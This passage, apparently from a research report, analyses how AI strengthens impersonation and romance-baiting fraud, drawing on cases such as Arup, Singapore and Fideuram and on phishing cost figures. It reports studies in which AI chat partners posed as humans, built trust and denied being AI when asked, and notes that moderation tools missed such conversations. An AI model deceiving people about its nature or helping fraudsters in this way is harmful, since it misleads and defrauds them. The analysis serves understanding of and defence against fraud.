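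Rank and Jacobson failed to repeat the result in 1977. According to Simply Psychology, this was probably because their nurses knew the drug and could justify a refusal by pointing to the harm an overdose would do. A title may therefore work best when the target knows too little about the request to argue with it. Ruth, for example, had no way of knowing which bank the supplier used.

Real impostors have also succeeded with only a phone call. For at least ten years from 1994, a man claiming to be a police officer phoned restaurants and grocery stores in the United States, mostly in small towns, and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. Managers in 30 states reported more than 70 such calls. A court acquitted the man who stood trial over a 2004 call in Kentucky, although police said the calls ended after his arrest. The cases show that some people will obey an extraordinary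 order from a voice they have never heard, but not how often the method worked, because nobody knows how many managers hung up.

The same approach still works and doesn't require AI. In a recent fraud in Singapore, impostors pose as bank or phone-company staff, tell people about an application they never made, and pass them on to supposed Ministry of Law officials. The ministry's *Advisory on Government Officials Impersonation Scams* reports at least 98 cases since February 2026 and losses of at least S$8.5 million, or about S$87,000 per case.

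### What AI adds to authority

With AI, an impostor can pose as a particular official instead of an invented one. In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail that sounded like Steve Moser, a senior officer at the county sheriff's office. The impostors also used Moser's photograph. In *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, Cole (2026) calls Moser the sheriff but also quotes a Sheriff Chris Blackmon, who said the impostors had cloned Moser's voice. Cole does not report that the resident paid anything. People in Georgia and Pennsylvania had recently reported similar calls about missed jury duty or arrest warrants, but did not mention voice clones.

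Most residents presumably don't know what Moser sounds like, so the clone may have added little to an ordinary confident voice. It would matter more to someone who hesitated and looked him up. A nurse who searched the staff list for Dr Smith would have found nobody, but a search for Moser would find a real officer with the right face, and any recording it found would match the voice. This would seem to confirm the call, though it would show only that Moser exists.

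Inside an organisation, the obvious official to imitate is the target's manager. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested this on 9,129 employees of a large university, including student workers. Each person received one of six emails. GPT-4, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote three, and a communications professional wrote the other three from the same instructions. All six seemed to come from inside the university, as if an impostor had taken over a real account.

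| Apparent sender and subject | Clicked, human version | Clicked, AI version | Entered details, human version | Entered details, AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| A university address, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| An unknown colleague, with a job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

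The supervisor's emails did far better than the others, whoever wrote them. Some of that gap may come from the subject, because fake job offers were the most common kind of phishing at the university and staff had probably seen them before. Several people said they had discussed professional development with their supervisor the same day the email arrived.

The human and AI versions of the supervisor's email had nearly the same click rate partly because the researchers edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. The groups were still large enough to show that the two rates were probably within about three percentage points of each other. The models of late 2026 write much better than GPT-4, but that may not help an impostor much here, because the supervisor's name supplied the authority and the writer only had to avoid undermining it.

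GPT-4 clearly beat the professional with the eclipse email. An email from a general university address may depend more on its wording. But with only one email from each writer, a better subject line could also explain the difference.

Authority had less effect on staff who supervised others. Of these, 6.5% entered details in response to an email from their own supervisor, compared with 11.7% of everyone else. Many of the others were student workers, so the difference may reflect experience as much as rank.

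AI can also produce the paperwork that goes with a title, such as an official letter or a contract. This is a smaller change, because scanners and word processors had already made letterheads easy to copy. Impostors who lack design skills or don't write the target's language well probably gain the most.

### Does urgency need AI?

AI can't make a false deadline any easier to invent, and it could even make urgency less useful. Impostors use pressure to stop people thinking about a request that would look odd on reflection. If AI helps them find a pretext that makes the request look ordinary, they have less reason to rush the target. Pressure is also risky because fraud warnings include advice to look out for it. The university in Bethany's study sent its staff this advice in a "Scam of the Week" email.

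The best available evidence from people who fell for an email fits this argument, but it is thin. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 463 people who had entered details, and 34 answered. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated four possible influences on their decision:

| Influence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The internal email address | 4.77 |
| Confidence about who the sender was | 4.51 |
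| Relevance to their interests | 4.35 |
| Urgency | 3.43 |

Bethany and colleagues nevertheless call urgency a key factor. That seems too strong, because the average rating of 3.43 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "somewhat agree". Some people did write that they were busy and stressed and followed the instructions without further thought. In the personalisation survey by Francia and colleagues, participants' comments suggested that urgency helped an email about as often as it hurt.

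Neither result measures the effect of urgency. Every email in Bethany's study was urgent, so there were no non-urgent emails to compare them with. People may also underestimate how much pressure affected them, just as the recipients of the mock prize offers seem to have misjudged what would tempt them. A fair test would send the same request with and without a deadline.

AI can strengthen urgency in one indirect way, by making an emergency sound real. Hearing a relative sob is more alarming than reading a text message about it. But AI improves only the voice here, since the impostor could already have written the same plea.

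### A meeting in which everyone was fake

Ruth's caller only had to claim that other people had approved the new bank details. Showing those people to the target is much harder, but impostors did it with AI in January 2024.

Their target worked in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design company. He received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction, and suspected phishing. The sender then invited him to a video meeting, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says was to include four to six staff. According to KTVZ, a US broadcaster, he put his doubts aside because the other people in the meeting, all of them fake, looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised.

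The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The impostors kept in touch with the employee by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. Within a week he had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Arup later confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the impostors had used fake voices and images.

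The technology was more limited than the result suggests. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, police believed that the impostors had made the meeting in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. The people on screen could not respond to the employee, so a single question might have exposed the fraud.

Authority and urgency helped prevent that question. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector with the Hong Kong police, told The Standard that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors. Chan added that impostors claim to be extremely busy and leave right after giving instructions, so that victims won't ask for clarification. The urgency hid a weakness in the AI, although AI had not made the urgency more effective.

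The case also shows how a fraud can survive suspicion. The secrecy in the email made the employee suspicious, and the meeting seemed to provide the evidence he needed to settle his doubts. But the impostors had arranged the meeting, so it was no more independent than the phone number that the Arizona State staff called back.

### Why a group is convincing, and why it used to be expensive

Agreement is good evidence when people reach it separately. Suppose, for illustration, that any one colleague would mistakenly approve a bogus payment one time in ten. Three colleagues who judged it separately would all approve it only one time in a thousand. If an impostor controls all three, they approve it every time, so their agreement is no evidence that the payment is genuine, even though the target sees the same three faces in both cases.

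A group can also discourage disobedience if nobody in it objects. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers, 43.6% of whom went up to the maximum voltage. Group pressure to disobey was one of eight factors that affected whether volunteers went that far. An impostor who supplies every other member of the group can make sure nobody applies that pressure.

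Before AI, an impostor who wanted to fake agreement among several people had to recruit accomplices, who expect a share of the money, may forget their story and can later testify. Accomplices could pose as strangers, like the one who brought forged notes to the barman in *The Real Hustle*, but no ordinary gang could pass on video for several of the target's own colleagues. With AI, an impostor can imitate any colleague who appears in enough public footage. Adding another person to a recording requires some more footage and computing rather than another share of the money.

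The Arup case doesn't show how much the group added, since the employee also saw and heard the finance chief. Impostors had already fooled people in one-to-one video calls, Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police told the South China Morning Post. In May 2024, according to the Hong Kong government, a fake finance chief persuaded an employee of another multinational to send nearly HK$4 million after a video conference of almost half an hour. But the Arup employee had already doubted the finance chief's email, and according to the police, the colleagues changed his mind.

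### Have impostors staged a group again?

Authority, urgency and apparent agreement have gained from AI, though few cases are known. The closest match to Arup came from Singapore in 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a victim who received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet. An email then asked for urgent funding connected with the Straits of Hormuz. It included what looked like an official letter of guarantee with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's signature, promising repayment within 15 business days. The police do not say whether AI produced the letter. The victim also signed a non-disclosure agreement, which gave him a reason not to discuss the request.

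He then joined a Zoom meeting that appeared to include Singapore's president and prime minister, Canada's foreign minister, and representatives of the investment company BlackRock. Someone introduced him as one of the private-sector participants. After several briefings, the fake prime minister closed the meeting and acknowledged his attendance. A supposed lawyer followed up, and the victim transferred at least S$4.9 million. He discovered the fraud when he became uneasy and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

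This meeting, too, seems to have been mostly a recording. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) notes that the speech did not match the speakers' lips and all came through a single account. The pretext made these signs easier to miss, because a guest at a ministerial briefing expects to sit and listen. The impostors could also have reused most of the recording for other victims, changing only the parts that mentioned this one.

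Other impostors introduce the people who seem to agree one at a time. In March 2025 a fake chief financial officer told the finance director of a multinational in Singapore to join a video conference and contact a law firm. A supposed lawyer then called him to stress confidentiality. The Singapore Police Force (2025) and its Hong Kong counterpart traced and withheld more than US$499,000 of the scam's proceeds.

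US prosecutors describe the same sequence on a much larger scale. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), an indictment accuses three people of using AI to imitate chief executives' voices or faces and then posing as lawyers supposedly working on the same deal. The alleged losses between July 2024 and February 2026 exceed $129 million. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* adds that the defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies. No court has yet tested these allegations.

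This method gives the target a second opinion without a meeting. It gains less from AI because the target has usually never met the lawyer, so any confident stranger could play the part. AI mainly helps in impersonating the executive who introduces the lawyer.

Convincingly impersonating one person may still be enough for an enormous theft. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an Italian bank lost nearly €100 million after its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. Cole, apparently describing the same fraud, writes that the impostors used AI to clone the managing partner of a law firm.

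### Which of the three gains most?

AI helps impostors most with apparent agreement, because a small group can now use public footage to fake a meeting of the target's own colleagues, which almost no impostor could stage before. It helps less with authority, mainly when an impostor can copy the voice and face of a real official, and it adds almost nothing to urgency.

That ranking reflects how much easier the cues have become to fake, so it does not imply that staged groups will soon be common. The Hong Kong government says police there recorded only three fraud cases involving AI deepfakes of any kind between January and November 2024, although victims may not report a fraud or realise that it involved AI. A staged meeting still takes more preparation than a phone call, and it makes sense mainly when the sum is large and the target is too doubtful to trust one person, as the Arup employee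 was before he joined the video call.

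## Can software win a person's trust over days or weeks?

Romance-baiting is much slower than a staged meeting. An impostor builds a close relationship with a stranger over weeks, then steers the victim to a fake investment. Ruth's caller made one friendly joke, but a romance-baiting victim may get months of daily messages. The fraud relies on the liking heuristic and two related habits. People take steady attention as a sign that someone cares about them, and after agreeing to a small step, they tend to find the next one easier to accept.

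By Donath's standard, attention used to be a good cue. Someone who writes every morning and remembers your sister's exam is giving you time they can't give to anyone else, and few people would do that for someone they didn't care about. Before AI, criminal syndicates faked this attention by forcing other people to write the messages.

### Why friendly talk takes most of the labour

Much of what is known about this work comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds, the sites in Southeast Asia where syndicates house their workers and often hold them captive. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The fraud they described has three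 stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Workers message many strangers and drop the unpromising ones | Low-level workers |
| Relationship | Friendly or romantic talk every day, for weeks or months | Low-level workers |
| Money | The victim makes small investments that seem to pay off, then larger ones | Senior staff |

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% ran the final stage, managed the business, laundered the money and looked after the computers. The paper's abstract gives 87% as the figure for this kind of fraud in general, but other operations may divide the work differently.

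The figure also doesn't separate the first stage from the second. The second presumably takes more work, because one opening message can go to thousands of people, while a relationship needs new replies every day from someone who remembers what the victim has said. Workers therefore give up early on people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts.

The slow pace makes each request seem small. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which used an AI system to pose as a potential victim, describes a fraudster who waited five days before asking to switch to another messaging platform. One victim interviewed by Gressel and colleagues refused to invest for a long time. The impostor praised this caution, then suggested that the victim help manage the impostor's own account, which sounded like a favour rather than a risk. "I fell into the trap gradually," the victim said. Impostors also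 supply early profits, which victims can often withdraw, to make the investment seem real.

From late 2024 the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI in this work, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies. One said, "I do not speak a single word English." *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation for the nonprofit C4ADS, examined two sets of commercial software that compound workers used. The products translated between more than 100 languages, suggested replies, helped workers pose as professionals in fields they might know nothing about, and monitored the workers. These tools helped people do the job faster, but none of the insiders reported software that ran the whole relationship stage by itself.

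### A week with two strangers

To test whether software could do that, Gressel's team recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI, mainly using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. The conversations were platonic, and both partners followed similar plans based on real fraudsters' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

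In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), the 22 people who finished the week trusted the AI more than the human, with average scores of 3.78 and 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner, and less certain for reliableness, which covers things like keeping promises. This fits the liking heuristic well, because people felt closer to the AI without clearly thinking it more dependable.

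Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. One praised it as "a very good listener", and another called its companionship "almost addictive". When the requests came, 46% of participants did what the AI asked, compared with 18% who did what the human asked.

The compliance rates are weaker evidence than the trust scores. With 22 participants, the 46% who complied with the AI's request are about ten people, and the 18% who complied with the human's are four. Everyone received both requests, so only people who complied with just one of them help show a difference. The difference would be statistically significant by the usual standard only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. Gressel and colleagues call it significant but don't report a test for it.

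The partners also recommended different apps, because identical requests might have made participants suspicious. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the AI suggested a productivity app and, Greenberg reports, claimed to have programmed it. Trying a friend's own app is a favour, which people may find harder to refuse than a game recommendation. As in the Arizona State calls, the difference in pretext could explain some of the gap.

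According to the paper, the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, although Greenberg's article describes the human as an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues accept that experienced fraudsters would probably have done better. The staff also chatted as part of their regular jobs, whereas workers in scam compounds face punishment for missing quotas. The experiment therefore shows that an AI could beat briefly trained people at friendly conversation, but it doesn't show that an AI could beat a syndicate.

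Ten of the 32 people who started the study withdrew, citing lack of time or interest. Their withdrawal probably inflates both compliance rates, though it does not necessarily bias the comparison, since everyone who stayed rated both partners. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the rates would have been about 31% and 13%. Many real targets escape because they lose interest, and the study made that less likely by requiring daily conversation. Participants also had more reason than a fraud victim to trust their partners, because a university had introduced them.

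### Why doubts came to nothing

Greenberg reports that only one of the 22 participants concluded on their own that a partner was an AI. But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly named it.

Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once you know it. That explains why the clues seemed clear afterwards, but not why so many people chose correctly, when guessing would have given about 11 right answers. Participants must have noticed real differences between the partners. It was also easier to identify the AI after the study than during the week, when they would have had to wonder, unprompted, whether a pleasant new friend was a machine. Afterwards they only had to choose between two partners, and they had a hint from the debriefing message, which described the AI as "designed to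 build trust".

Some participants had doubts during the week, usually because the AI seemed to know too much. They tended to settle these doubts by asking the AI, which denied being an AI. A participant who had found it suspiciously caring recalled, "once he said he's typing in between his work projects I believed him". When it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, an apology for being forgetful was enough to reassure them. Truth-default theory predicts this return to belief. The explanation came from the partner under suspicion, and participants couldn't check it by phone or video call because the study banned both.

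Asking a chat partner whether it is an AI is still an unreliable check. In a more recent test that Greenberg describes, the researchers had newer models pose as humans. When simply asked, Claude Opus 5 never admitted to being an AI, and ChatGPT 5.5 did so in fewer than half of the conversations. Both admitted it when told that such deception was unethical, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did not.

Automatic filters have trouble with the relationship stage because nothing in it looks harmful. Gressel's team ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The tools flagged some of them, but none of the flags were justified. One flagged message was a friendly joke misclassified as harassment.

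Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Greenberg that the experiment used a model that is no longer available and that its safeguards have improved. It said Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole frauds, including the request to invest, which is much easier to recognise as fraud than weeks of friendly talk.

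### Does it matter who people think is writing?

In a larger experiment, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026), 492 university students took turns answering questions with an unseen partner for 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from either real students or PaLM 2, a Google model that was already modest when the team used it in February 2024. When the questions were personal and emotional and the students believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students.

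Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better because it disclosed more about its supposed self. Attentive listening can't explain the result, because the researchers had prepared all the answers in advance and the partner could not react to what the student wrote. But the comparison was somewhat uneven, because the human answers came from only six people, who were told to answer each question within 90 seconds, which favoured short, spontaneous replies.

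Students who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but they still developed some closeness. An impostor who hides the AI therefore has an advantage over a companion that people know is artificial, so studies in which people know they are talking to software may underestimate what an impostor could do.

That may help explain a result that seems to point the other way. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence daily journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were less likely to respond in kind, and fewer kept up the habit afterwards than in the group that texted a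 person. If people stop replying, the relationship stage fails. But the trial measured loneliness, not trust, and a fraudster doesn't need to make anyone less lonely.

The week in Gressel's experiment was also short, since many real cases last months. The best evidence on longer contact comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 UK adults chatted with a version of Llama 3.1, an older open model, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were warm and sought a relationship, while others were cold and formal. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points.

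*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis that found a similar decline. Over seven short conversations, people grew less attracted to a chatbot and told it less about themselves.

People grew more attached even as the warm versions became less engaging. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about two points a week across the whole trial, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues also found that very warm versions were less appealing than moderately warm ones. If people react the same way to a supposed human, a romance-baiting victim might enjoy the conversations less after a month but find it harder to end them. An AI that is too affectionate too early would probably put people off. However, the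 participants knew they were talking to an AI, so their interest may have faded faster than a victim's would.

### Why people still do the typing

All 145 insiders stressed that senior specialists take over when the victim is ready to invest. They considered this stage too important to leave to software. The specialist has to improvise, notice and overcome hesitation, and keep the fake investment platform and payments working. A mistake can waste weeks of conversation. The stage is also short, so automating it would save little labour. These reasons depend on how reliable the software is, and Gressel's team asked about AI in late 2024 and 2025. The models of late 2026 are better at long, complicated tasks, but a syndicate would still risk a lot to save a few hours of an experienced worker's time.

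The relationship stage takes far more labour, so automation should be more attractive there. Insiders told Gressel's team that the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to AI models. Syndicates pay these workers little or nothing and often keep them in debt. They can also demand a ransom when a worker wants to leave, and one survivor's family paid $40,000. A syndicate that replaced its captive workers with software would save on food, housing and guards but lose the ransoms, so cheaper AI won't necessarily make captive labour unprofitable. The claim about costs rests on interviews with insiders, most of them low-level workers who would not have seen a syndicate's accounts.

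Reports since then suggest that AI has helped each worker handle more victims but hasn't replaced the workers. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, who posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. He was ordered to make each victim fall in love within four days. Using software built on American AI models, he typically chatted with more than 100 people per shift. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month, so he can't have had a real conversation with most of them. In Gressel's interviews, using AI to handle several victims at once was still at the trial stage.

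Syndicates also seem to be planning for more workers. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to support fake personas and long romantic conversations. The network also used it to advertise "chatter" jobs with free flights and meals, and to keep records of workers' debts. Earlier, OpenAI (2025) found accounts that appeared to be in Cambodia using its models to translate and write short comments for the same kind of fraud. Criminals seem to be using AI for more of the work, although two cases are too few to establish a trend.

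Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable, partly because police raids will make compounds harder to run. Fraudsters without a compound may fully automate first, because they have no captive workers to compare with the price of software and no ransoms to lose. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that such a fraud could operate from "somebody's two-bedroom apartment". It would also be harder to find, because investigators now get much of their information from the compounds and the people who escape them.

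## What does AI make cheap, and where has it turned up in fraud?

The price of labour matters outside scam compounds too. For decades it protected most people from tailored fraud, because they had too little money to be worth an impostor's time. AI can now do much of that work, so tailored fraud should spread to ordinary targets. Crime records can show only roughly whether it has.

### Why most people were not worth the effort

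In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley notes that most people ignore most security advice, yet rarely come to harm. Herley attributes this to criminals' need to make a profit. Their average gain per attempt, counting the attempts that fail, must exceed their average cost. That cost includes finding suitable victims and turning whatever they obtain into money.

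Herley calls a crime scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with generic phishing. Spear phishing was not scalable, because someone had to research each recipient. A criminal who works this way reaches far fewer people and has to earn more from each. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that this is possible only if a few people are worth far more than the rest and the criminal can see who they are. A company's finance department fits that description, but most households don't.

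Choosing victims is also hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 would pay, and a criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. The criminal must then find a visible sign, such as a job or an address, that is about 500 times as common among people who would pay as among people who wouldn't. Few signs are nearly that informative. In figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

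Each person who replies but never pays also takes up hours of a fraudster's time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this to explain why some fraudsters open with an absurd story, which puts off nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay. If software can answer the replies, fraudsters have less need to put anyone off, and their first messages may become more plausible.

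### What a click costs

In the Braunschweig phishing experiment by Czybik and colleagues, an expert spent seven minutes on each personalised email, which comes to about $2.33 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, including web searches and computing. The expert's emails got more clicks, so the difference in cost per click was smaller, but the AI was still cheaper.

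| | Written by hand | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $2.33 | $0.03 |
| Clicks per 100 emails delivered | 24 | 10 |
| Cost per click | about $10 | about $0.30 |
| Cost per extra click, compared with a generic email | about $13 | about $0.65 |

The last row excludes clicks that a generic email would have got from similar staff. It is the fairer measure of what personalisation costs, and the AI's emails are still about 20 times cheaper on that measure.

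The $20 hourly wage is debatable, since a phishing expert would charge more and a captive worker in a scam compound costs far less. But human-written emails would match the AI's cost per click only if the worker cost about 60 cents an hour and wrote as well as the expert did. Captive labour may still be cheaper than AI for months of chat, as insiders told Gressel's team, but it could hardly compete on one-off emails.

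The three-cent figure also leaves out the cost of setting up the system and sending the emails. If set-up cost $5,000, writing by hand would be cheaper for anyone who wanted fewer than about 530 clicks, which would take the AI roughly 5,100 emails. The set-up wouldn't be worthwhile for an impostor with fifty targets, but one with 50,000 would save a great deal and could reuse the system.

### From a few rich targets to everyone

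If one click in 100 ends in a theft, personalised emails cost about $970 per theft when a person writes them and $29 when AI does. A theft of $700, the median loss in the FTC's impostor reports, would not cover the cost of writing by hand but would cover the AI's cost many times over, so AI would make it profitable to send personalised emails to people with ordinary bank balances.

Cheap emails also make it less important to choose targets well. In Herley's example, the criminal needed one success in 20 attempts. If each attempt costs 78 times less and a success brings in the same amount, one in about 1,560 is enough. The visible sign then has to be only about six times as common among people who would pay as among people who wouldn't, instead of 500 times. A job title might well meet that lower threshold.

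Herley points out that a fraudulent message sent to millions of people also alerts the people whose job is to block it. Personalised emails all differ, so they are harder to recognise as one campaign. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues exposed it to. However, the researchers reused a small set of invented senders, so blocking those names would have stopped the emails once somebody had noticed the pattern.

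### Why a click is not a theft

The Braunschweig experiment ended once recipients clicked. A real impostor still has to obtain a password or a payment, and then keep the money. Herley considers keeping the money the tightest limit on theft from bank accounts. Stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the account balances because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore need money mules, people who accept a transfer and send it on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the payments start to bounce.

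As messages get cheaper, moving the money becomes a larger part of the total cost. Suppose moving the money costs $300 per theft. Switching from hand-written to AI emails then makes the emails 97% cheaper but cuts the total cost by 74%, from about $1,270 to about $330. Halving the cost of the AI emails would save the criminal less than another $15 per theft.

Some criminals seem to specialise in this step. In *Three Charged in Money Laundering Conspiracy Using New Hampshire Business*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire (2026), accuses three men of laundering the proceeds of many cases of business email compromise. In that fraud, someone posing as an executive or supplier gets an organisation to send money, as Ruth's caller did.

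An impostor who persuades the victim to pay avoids part of the problem, because the account holder makes the transfer. Cryptocurrency removes more of it, since no bank can reverse the payment. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 84% of losses to investment fraud but less than 3% of losses to business email compromise. Companies mostly pay by bank transfer, which gives them some chance of getting the money back. Convincing messages that are easy to produce should therefore help investment fraudsters more than people who impersonate executives.

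### What victims told the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion. Of those complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI and reported losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints of that type | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
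| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and false friendship | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Government impostors | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All complaints, including other types | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

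Investment fraud made up about 71% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI describes fake investment clubs that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives, and fraudsters who use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently. Those methods rely mainly on authority and liking. Calls impersonating a relative in distress, the best-known use of voice clones, accounted for a little over $5 million, less than 1% of the losses in AI-related complaints.

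The FBI's breakdown is incomplete. The figures for individual types add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, so the true figure for investment fraud could be somewhat higher. There is no trend to examine because the FBI did not count complaints about AI before 2025.

### Why the count can mislead in both directions

Victims mention AI in a complaint only if they suspect it was used. The FBI notes that victims reported more than $8 billion in investment losses but linked only $632 million of that to AI, and concludes that many don't realise how far AI is involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* repeats that reasoning. The conclusion is probably right, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the gap would be the same if the other frauds hadn't used AI.

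Evidence from the fraudsters' side is more persuasive. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia. If the compound insiders who told Gressel's team that they used ChatGPT daily are typical, AI played some part in most of that $7.2 billion, many times the amount victims linked to AI. Often, though, AI helped by translating or polishing messages, and some victims would have lost their money without it.

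Victims are least likely to notice AI in written messages. In the table, phishing has the lowest share of complaints that mention AI, although personalised emails are among the cheapest things AI can produce. A victim may notice an odd voice or lips that don't match the words, but a well-written email looks like any other. The count therefore overrepresents the uses of AI that people can see or hear.

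Victims can also suspect AI where there was none, just as players of the online listening game rejected many real recordings as fake. Some may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to admit they trusted an ordinary liar. Some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a bogus AI investment.

The figures also depend on which victims detect and report the use of AI. Companies that mentioned AI in a complaint about business email compromise had lost $224,000 on average, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints. AI may make these frauds more lucrative, but a company that has lost a large sum is also more likely to pay for an investigation, which may turn up a voice clone that nobody would have looked for after a small loss. People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of those that mentioned AI. Fraudsters may use AI less against older people,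 or older people may be slower to suspect it.

The $893 million figure probably underestimates losses from frauds that used AI in any way. It could be higher or lower than the losses AI caused, because it includes frauds that would have worked without AI and misses others that succeeded because of AI that nobody noticed.

### A voice the chairman knew

Individual cases can show what AI did, if investigators have reconstructed the fraud. The Italian bank fraud began in February 2026, when the chairman of Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's biggest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers for an international deal. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram sembra uscita da un film* (2026), drawing on reporting by the newspaper Corriere della Sera, says the message also mentioned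 technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting directly. This pretext explained why such a large bank needed its subsidiary to pay, which was the strangest part of the request. The amount, close to €100 million, was not unusual for such a deal, and Fideuram manages €450 billion.

Next, the chairman got a call from someone claiming to be the managing partner of a big law firm's Italian office. He knew that lawyer personally, and the voice sounded right. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm gave him the account details. He asked Fideuram's finance director to make the payments, and €95 million went abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the impostors used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

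The recognised voice was probably the main reason the request led to a payment. Anyone can send a message in a chief executive's name, but here a second person, whom the chairman knew, seemed to confirm it on a call. The cloned voice therefore also made it look as if two people agreed. The chairman might have accepted the request even without the call.

The chairman himself instructed the finance staff, so the impostors did not have to deceive them. If the staff had called him back to check, he would have confirmed the instruction.

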